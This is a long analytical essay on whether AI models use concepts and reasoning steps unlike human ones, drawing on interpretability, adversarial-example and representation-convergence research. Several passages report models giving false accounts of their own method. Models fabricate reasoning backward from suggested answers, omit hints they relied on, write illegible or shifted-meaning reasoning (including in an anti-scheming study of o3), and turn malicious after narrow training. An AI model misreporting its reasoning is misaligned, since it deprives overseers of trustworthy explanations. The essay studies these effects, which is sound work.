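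People communicate in finite descriptions, such as sentences, formulas or programs. If Σ is the alphabet, the set of all finite strings of its symbols is L = Σ*. Someone could put these strings in a numbered list, with the shortest first, so there are only as many as there are whole numbers. Let D be the set of properties that some string describes. D can't be larger than L, so

|D| ≤ |ℕ|.

As an idealisation, Pierucci and colleagues treat Z as infinite. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a set always has more subsets than members, so

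|𝒫(Z)| > |Z| ≥ |ℕ|.

It follows that 𝒫(Z) \ D isn't empty. In other words, some properties of the model's states have no finite description.

Cantor's method shows how to construct a property that no description picks out. It starts with a numbered list of all the describable properties and a numbered list of different states. The new property includes the first state exactly when the first property on the list leaves it out, includes the second state exactly when the second property leaves it out, and so on. The new property differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so it is not one of the describable properties.

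Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties. The four-state device has 2⁴ = 16, including {1,3}, the property that "dax" tracks. Someone could in principle describe any property by listing its states, but the list may be very long. A network with 1,000 states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ properties, but there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits (about 110 characters of ordinary text), so fewer than one property in 2¹⁰⁰ can have a description that short. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ states, and almost none of its properties has a description that anyone could write down.

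The mathematics is correct, but it covers all possible properties, and, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all of these play no part in what the model does.

A stronger objection is that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are themselves a finite description. For the clerk's model they would fill about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Together with the weights, the phrase "the states from which this network goes on to refuse" defines a property exactly, and any other distinction the network's computation draws can be defined the same way. So every property that a real model uses has a finite description. The remaining problem is length, and we can't tell from the counting argument how short a description of the model's actual concepts might be.

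We can't conclude that a language model has concepts beyond human grasp just because it has more possible properties than humans have sentences to describe them. The same argument would apply to two humans. If the activity of one person's neurons can vary continuously, her brain has more possible properties than another person has sentences to describe them, yet people still share concepts. Even a glass of water has more properties than anyone could describe, if the positions of its molecules vary continuously.

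### The conjecture that alien concepts are few

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *alien concepts* as machine concepts that play a causal part in a model's computation but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. A concept that people could learn with effort or from a good explanation doesn't count. Their definition is close to what this section means by an ungraspable concept.

They conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have "few, or no" alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a broader version of this the *principle of explanatory optimism*. The strong form says that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, at least within some complexity class. The weak form says that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and good explanations.

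Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They argue instead that interpretability research depends on it, because researchers couldn't make progress if most of a model's concepts were incomprehensible. This dependence is a good reason to want to know whether the principle is true, but it isn't evidence for the principle.

Another part of their paper suggests a possible argument for it. Models can handle cases outside their training data only if they have found regularities in that data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A useful concept should therefore be much simpler than an arbitrary property from the counting argument. But a concept that is simpler than the data may still be far too complicated for a person, and even a short description can be unhelpful. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone a better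 understanding than the original file.

The weak form also has a problem as a reason for trust, because explaining "most" behaviour may leave out the cases that matter. An owner who read "dax" as "green" could be right most of the time but wrong in one of the rare states. A safety researcher would need to know whether the unexplained behaviour includes situations where a mistake does serious harm.

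### What would count as evidence?

Pierucci and colleagues suggest a way to look for candidates for such concepts. Researchers would start with a pattern in the model's activations rather than a human label. They would check that the pattern recurs across different prompts, change it to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. They would then confirm the result on fresh data, because a search through enough patterns will turn up a few striking ones by chance. A pattern is a candidate if it passes these tests but every attempt to say what it means gives a poor or unstable description.

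Passing the test would show that the model probably has a machine-only concept, but not that humans could never grasp it. The concept of blood groups would have passed in 1850, and Landsteiner worked it out half a century later.

It is hard to prove that no human can grasp a concept. A failed lesson doesn't prove it, because the teacher, the learner or the explanation might be at fault. Scores for how closely human and machine concepts overlap don't prove it either, because people may still be able to learn a concept that is now outside the overlap. A single successful lesson, however, proves that people can grasp a concept, and some chess grandmasters have already learned concepts from AlphaZero.

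Failures can still be informative if researchers vary the conditions. Learners who have grasped a concept should be able to sort new cases without the AI and notice its mistakes. If those who fail improve with written notes and more time, the problem was probably memory, as it may have been for the child at the chessboard. If they improve only as the list of labelled examples gets longer, and do no better than chance on cases unlike those on the list, they are memorising the examples rather than learning the concept. Repeated failures of this kind, with different teachers and instruments, would make it more likely that there is nothing short enough to teach.

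To test the claim that alien concepts are few, researchers would also need a fair sample. If they choose patterns that already have convincing human labels, people will understand most of them. They could instead sample at random from the patterns that most affect the model's behaviour, and measure what proportion of these people can learn to use. A high proportion would support Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture for that model. If people still could not learn a large share of the patterns after many years and every kind of teaching, that would count against it, although Locke could have cited a similar record of failure when he judged that the science of matter was beyond us.

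## Do AI systems reach answers by steps unlike ours?

Whatever concepts a model has, it may combine them in ways that no person would. Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the answers and most people learned much the same method at school.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5, without starting from the last digits and carrying the one.

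The researchers also asked the model how it got this answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

Tracing a path takes preparation because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The team trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million simpler units, called *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, the team checked features more exactly by giving the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting where each feature was active. A feature for sums of a certain size, for example, appeared as a diagonal band. The team then calculated how strongly the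 active features influenced one another, dropped the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main routes from the question to the answer.

The diagram describes the imitation, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, also tested it on the original model by reversing the activity of particular features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the size estimate did not affect the last-digit path.

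The last-digit path depends on features for particular pairs, such as 6 and 9, and the design of the network partly explains why. A feature adds up a contribution u(a) from the first number and a contribution v(b) from the second, and becomes active if the total is above zero. Suppose that one feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then

u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0.

Adding these and regrouping gives

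[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0,

so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step. The model needs something in between, and it has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as schoolchildren do.

The model uses this table in some unexpected places. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was also active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to work out the year of publication. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

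### What the mismatch shows

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false account to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whose writers carried the one. It learned to add through many small adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, but these did not teach it to describe the resulting method. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people, too, confidently gave wrong reasons for their own behaviour.

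The explanation is unfaithful, but anyone can still use it to confirm that 36 plus 59 is 95. It is a poor guide to when the model will make mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect errors in sums with a lot of carrying, but the two-path method should have trouble when the estimate falls halfway between two possible answers. For example, if the last digit is 5 and the estimate is 90, 85 and 95 are equally close.

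Every part of the circuit has a label in plain English. "Ends in 6" and "about 92" are human concepts, and a shopper uses both kinds when checking a bill by estimating the total and then looking at the pennies. The procedure is unusual, but it isn't evidence that the model uses concepts humans lack.

Generalising from this to the rest of the model would be a mistake. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If some circuits consist of features that nobody can label, the model probably uses them on the other three quarters of the prompts.

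### Addition on a clock face

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B represent numbers. They found that each model represents a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units, respectively. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, so they call the structure a helix.

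The model adds by turning each dial by the first number and then by the second. For 7 + 5, each unit on the dial of ten is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees. The position at 72 degrees is 2, so the sum ends in 2. On the dial of a hundred, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so the two numbers are at 25.2 and 18 degrees. These add up to 43.2 degrees, the position of 12.

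A network works with coordinates instead of angles. On a dial that turns once every T units, the number a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). If x and y are the angles of the two numbers, school trigonometry gives the coordinates of their sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the dial of ten, 7 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 5 is at (−1, 0). The formulas give (0.31, 0.95), which is again the position of 2.

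This method has a forerunner in a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network only to add numbers that wrap round to 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. They found that it places the inputs on circles and combines them with the formulas above. It then gives every candidate answer c a score on each dial,

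cos(2π(a + b − c)/T),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right, and adds up the scores. With the dials of ten and a hundred, some of the scores for 7 + 5 would be:

| Candidate | Dial of 10 | Dial of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 17 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.81 |

The numbers 11 and 12 have almost the same position on the dial of a hundred, and 12 and 22 have the same position on the dial of ten, but the positions on both dials together identify 12.

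Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence that the small network worked this way. It relied on five dials, and its accuracy fell to chance when they removed those five. Removing the other 95% of possible dials made it slightly more accurate.

The evidence for the large models is good but less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This pushed GPT-J towards the right answer nearly as strongly as the actual activations for the right number did (7.2 against 8.3 on their measure), while a fit without the helix's circular components scored only 3.1. They also identified which layers of GPT-J build the helix for the sum and which read the answer from it. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for the sum, and they only suspect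 that the model uses the trigonometric formulas there. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in GPT-J.

This method is less strange than the trigonometry makes it sound. The last wheel of a mechanical odometer is a dial with ten positions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark note that decimal notation has the structure of their helix. Their account also resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since a slow dial gives the rough size and a fast one gives the last digit. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, though some of the features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit any dial. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes the process differently, with separate groups of neurons for the units, the tens and so on, and finds these groups in a wide range of models.

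AI systems may not all use the same method to solve a given problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings was enough to make small networks learn a different mechanism for the same sums.

### When the analysis makes a method look alien

Researchers sometimes make a method look stranger than it is by analysing it with the wrong tools. Small networks can also learn multiplication with numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock. For some time their method looked complicated, because analysis suggested that they used nearly every possible dial at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from an analysis suited to addition rather than multiplication. A transform made for multiplication revealed a few clean dials.

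The network turns multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Suppose that only the remainder after division by 7 counts. The powers of 3 are then 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat, so adding exponents is like moving round a dial with six positions. Since 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, the network can multiply them by adding 2 and 4 to get 6. The sixth power is 1, which is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. An observer who had only the older analysis might have concluded that the network used concepts foreign to people, although the mathematics was centuries old.

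### Regularities that people cannot see

So far every ingredient has been familiar, at least to a mathematician. Image recognition provides better evidence that networks use regularities people don't perceive.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. An altered photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person, but the network labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations often change real patterns in the input that help the network predict the correct label, although many researchers had seen such mistakes as flaws in the networks.

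"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that gives each image x a number, shifted so that its average is zero. Suppose there are only two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is *robust* if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the worst small change allowed. Floppy ears are a robust feature of dogs because nobody can remove them by adjusting each pixel a little. A *non-robust* feature is useful on ordinary images, but an adversary can reverse it with a tiny change.

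To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took an image, of a dog for example, and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They then labelled the image "cat" and did the same with thousands of others, producing a training set that would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

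On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten categories, a network trained on invisibly altered images with randomly chosen wrong labels classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The network trained on these labels still scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the invisible alterations that was also true of ordinary photographs.

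The result has held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended it. But the result doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention some that exploit no useful feature and from which a new network can't learn anything. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

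Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features must overlap. The overlaps usually do little harm, because few features are active at once, but an adversary can make them add up. If a "cat" feature overlaps with a hundred others by 0.05 each, raising each of those by 0.1 raises "cat" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the networks easier to fool, and that training them to resist adversaries reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly.

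Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the mislabelled pictures. They think the invisible alterations contain jumbled pieces of the circuits that networks use to recognise cats. A new network could still learn something true from these alterations, but what it learns might be a mixture of fairly ordinary features rather than one distinction that people lack. I doubt the 2019 experiment alone can decide between these readings, and Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

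*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds such features throughout medical images, where they look like noise to a person. A classifier could therefore be right about a scan for a reason that no radiologist can see. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features can also mislead networks on unaltered photographs. It mentions a 2023 argument that these features help only when networks learn from labelled examples, which would make them shortcuts for one kind of training rather than a generally better way to interpret images.

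A person looking at a picture cannot perceive its non-robust features.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it resembles ours, and otherwise *strange*. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also uses the same mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku is outwardly familiar when it adds 36 and 59. Its account of carrying the one makes it seem inwardly familiar too, but it uses a different mechanism.

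Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the distinction to argue that a bizarre mistake reveals a blind spot in an AI system, but doesn't on its own place the system low on some general scale of intelligence. When a network mistakes an obvious dog for a cat, critics often conclude that it never understood dogs or cats and has only superficial statistics. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they see no neutral way to weigh the many possible goals and environments against each other. People have blind spots too, and nobody takes optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

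This seems right about general intelligence, but their reading of Ilyas and colleagues goes further than the evidence. They describe the fooled networks as "responding reasonably, but using an alien reasoning process". The experiment shows that networks detect and respond to predictive features that people miss, but it doesn't show how the networks reason. And when an adversarial example exploits only a blind spot in one network's weights, the response is not reasonable.

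Strange errors also matter more for trust than the comparison with illusions suggests. Psychologists have catalogued many illusions, and most people share them, so engineers can design instruments and road signs around them. Radiologists often hesitate over the same blurred scans, so a hospital can send those for a second opinion, but it won't know which scans to send if a classifier fails on ones that look clear.

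A system can also make a familiar error without taking familiar steps. If a model answered 85 to 36 + 59, a teacher would assume that it forgot to carry the one. But the two-path method, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, would also give 85 if the estimate were 88 instead of 92, because 85 is the nearest number to 88 that ends in 5.

### Does written reasoning reveal the process?

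Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the one came after its answer, so it can't have affected the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, because the model uses that text as input when it continues. A model multiplying two long numbers, for example, can write down partial results and use them, as a person would on paper. Such reasoning is therefore more likely to be faithful to how the model reached its answer, though it isn't guaranteed to be.

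Lindsey and colleagues found that the same model sometimes calculated a result and sometimes worked backward from an answer it had been given. When a problem required the square root of 64, the model worked out that it was 8, even when given a misleading hint about the final answer. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model had no evident way to calculate. The researchers told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. A reader would have thought the model had calculated its way to 4, but it had started from 4. Whenever the researchers suggested a different final answer, the reasoning led to that one instead.

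Most tests of faithfulness don't look inside the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions. More training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

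The same Claude model did much better on another test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) planted no hints. It asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Some models tended to say yes both times, with a plausible argument for each. This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned in writing. Neither this test nor the hint test measures faithfulness in general, because the hint test counts only missing mentions of a hint, and a model can avoid contradictions without describing its process accurately.

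The evaluation organisation METR offered a partial explanation in August 2025, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it. When METR used clues that took work to exploit, the written reasoning nearly always showed that work. So written reasoning seems most informative about steps that a model can't do without writing them out. All these tests used models now well behind the best ones, and more capable models may need to write out fewer steps. Pachocki gives this as one reason OpenAI can rely less on written reasoning.

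### Reasoning that people cannot read

Even when a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer, people may struggle to read it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported an early case in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and a required format, without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning became hard to read and switched between languages. For the later model R1, DeepSeek also rewarded a higher proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

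The small loss shows that readability and accuracy can conflict, but it is weak evidence that the model reasons in ways unlike ours. The text was in human languages, and a bilingual reader could have followed much of it. There is no particular reason to expect a model to stick to one language if it isn't rewarded for doing so.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 reasoning models and found that most of those outside the Claude family sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear answer. The passages became less readable as the questions got harder. When Jose made a model answer from only the readable parts, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped it answer. But when he sampled many attempts at the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely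 to be correct. The unreadable passages might be a useful shorthand, or partly a leftover from training that does little harm.

The meanings of ordinary words can also shift in a model's reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes reasoning in which OpenAI's model o3 repeatedly uses words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways that don't fit normal English. This is harder to notice than a change of language, because readers may assume the usual meaning and think they have understood.

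Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained GPT-2, a small and old language model, to reason without putting its steps into words. Normally a model has to reduce its internal state to one word or piece of a word before it can continue. They instead fed the state itself, a list of 768 numbers, back in as the next input. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 pieces of text, so each written piece can carry at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. At 16 bits per number, the list can hold 12,288 bits, although the model surely uses only part of this.

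On logic puzzles that required planning, the model scored 97.0% when it reasoned with internal vectors and 77.5% when it reasoned in writing, but on school mathematics problems it scored 34.1% with vectors and 42.9% in writing. The vector reasoning also had a human starting point, because Hao and colleagues first trained the model on written steps and then replaced these with vectors a few at a time.

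Researchers could sometimes translate one of the model's vectors back into text by looking at which words it made most likely. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints on each of three days, and the question is how far he runs in total. A pupil might first work out that he runs 9 sprints, or that he runs 180 metres a day. The model's first vector made both 9 and 180 likely, so the model seems to have begun both calculations at once.

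## Are AI concepts moving closer to human ones?

People and AI systems learn about the same world, so they might end up with similar concepts, even if they combine them differently. If the similarity grows as models improve, machine-only concepts could be a temporary problem. Most of the evidence for growing similarity comes from comparing models with one another, but comparisons with people have more mixed results.

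### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data for different purposes. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a network trained on enough of either should learn much the same things about the world.

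Nobody can compare two networks' activations number by number, because the third number in one has nothing to do with the third number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. They give both networks the same inputs and find each input's k nearest neighbours, meaning the k other inputs with the most similar activations. If A(i) and B(i) are the two networks' sets of neighbours for input i, the score is the average over all inputs of

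|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k.

Suppose k is 2 and the input is a photograph of a robin. The robin's nearest neighbours are a sparrow and a thrush in one network, and a sparrow and a bat in the other. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so the robin contributes 0.5 to the average. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by giving the first a picture from Wikipedia and the second the picture's caption.

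Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two networks shared fewer than two of each picture's ten nearest neighbours on average. This is still far above chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on the 1,024 pictures used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

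They expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these, and training also tends to favour simple solutions. For an idealised world, they support this with a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations occur close together. After perfect training, the similarity between two observations a and b in such a network would equal, up to a constant,

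PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, they occur together five times as often as expected by chance. A network that learned only from pictures and one that learned only from words would arrive at the same value if every event had exactly one picture and one description.

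Real pictures and their descriptions don't contain exactly the same information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions raised the similarity scores, which suggests that missing information accounts for part of the gap.

### How much of the convergence is real?

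*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measure it. Several common measures, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs instead of just the nearest neighbours. These measures can give a high score to networks that have nothing in common.

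Suppose that two unrelated networks produce random activations for n inputs, with dₓ numbers per input in one and dᵧ in the other. If each number has a variance of 1, the squared covariances between the two sets of numbers add up, on average, to

dₓdᵧ / (n − 1).

The similarity score expected by chance is above zero and grows with the size of the networks. CKA rescales the raw score, but a chance score of roughly d/n remains when each network represents each of n inputs with d numbers. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, d was up to eight times n, so larger models could seem more alike just because they were larger.

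Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models allow 1,600. The best of 1,600 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that remained was due to chance. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and converted each real score s into

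(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s was below the threshold. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 would become 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that performance and similarity are linked only under nearest-neighbour measures.

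Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, named after Plato's student Aristotle. They propose that capable networks increasingly match in which things they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place things. Two networks could both place robins next to sparrows and still differ in whether they place birds in general closer to fish or to aircraft.

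### Agreement between models is not agreement with people

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they use human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could separately learn the same distinction, one that people have no adequate description of. The non-robust features in image networks may be an example, because one network could learn them from another but no person could see them.

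Huh and colleagues do offer some evidence about people. When they worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in pictures or text, the resulting arrangement roughly matched how people perceive colours. They also cite similarities between neural networks and brains, but *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) notes that they do so only briefly. They warn that AI researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so convergence towards human-like representations might reflect that choice, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

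Similarity scores also don't establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a pattern in a network becomes active for every ripe tomato in a set of test pictures. It might represent ripe tomatoes, or anything round and red. If the set contains no other round red objects, the scores will be the same either way, and the network could match a person's classifications on every test picture but differ on a red snooker ball.

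### Natural abstractions

The researcher John Wentworth has a different reason to expect shared concepts, one that applies to people as well as AIs. According to his *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most of the detail in any part of the physical world makes no difference far away, and a few summary quantities carry nearly all the information that does. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict how the rest of the gearbox moves. Wentworth expects many kinds of minds to learn these summaries, and expects them to be the concepts that people already use. Even if the rest of the hypothesis is true, the summaries might not match human concepts.

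Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. A *latent* is something a mind doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Let Λ be a latent that explains two observations, X₁ and X₂. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
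- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

For example, suppose a machine prints two cards, both on red paper or both on blue, and rolls a separate die for each card's number. The paper's colour is a natural latent because anyone can tell it from either card alone, and someone who knows it learns nothing about one card from the number on the other.

Suppose an AI explains the cards with a strange concept of its own, which also accounts for every connection between them. Whatever else that concept contains, the colour can in principle be worked out from it. If the concept left the colour open, seeing that the first card was red would give the AI new information about the second card, so the concept would have missed a connection.

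Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI's concept might be "everything about the first card", which leaves no connection between the cards unexplained. A human concept is then certain to translate only if people can work it out from the first card alone, and likewise from the second alone, since the AI's concept might instead be "everything about the second card".

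Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. For example, any sizeable region of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature reading, and distant regions have little else in common. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

The guarantee applies only when both minds make the same predictions about the two observations and can explain every connection between them. Doctors in 1850 could not predict which transfusions would be safe, so the theorem would not have guaranteed that an AI's blood groups corresponded to anything in their medicine. AI is most valuable where it predicts better than people, and the guarantee does not cover those cases.

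The theorem also gives no method for finding a translation and no estimate of its length. Some human concepts may not be natural latents. The concept of justice, for example, probably depends on human instincts and history in a way that the concept of a tree doesn't.

### Learning from human writing

Language models can learn human concepts more directly, since they train mostly on what people have written. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that training on a great deal of text teaches a model to simulate many kinds of people, because predicting the next line of a story requires keeping track of what the characters know and want. On their view, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful Assistant. They say that human concepts and ways of thinking seem to be "the native language in which AI assistants operate".

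They support this partly with interpretability research. Features that researchers find in a model before the later training usually represent similar things after it. In some experiments, researchers have also trained a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found it became malicious in unrelated conversations. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers traced much of this change to a feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The model seems to have drawn on a familiar type of person instead of developing a new kind of motive.

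If that is typical, dangerous behaviour in AI assistants should come from recognisable traits such as ambition or resentment, and researchers can look for those. But a model can simulate a human-like character using processes unlike a human's. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had actually added the numbers another way. So the persona argument is better evidence about an assistant's apparent goals and personality than about all the concepts the model uses.

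Marks and colleagues also warn that representations a model first learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it learned later. If so, researchers will mostly notice the earlier ones. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training after the initial stage on human text could teach models more that doesn't come from human characters, and that unfamiliar data, such as genomes or industrial sensor readings, might do the same. In February 2026 they reported no sense that the large increase in such later training during 2025 had made their account less useful, though they called this an intuitive impression. Their argument doesn't apply to systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games.

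### Will the gap widen again?

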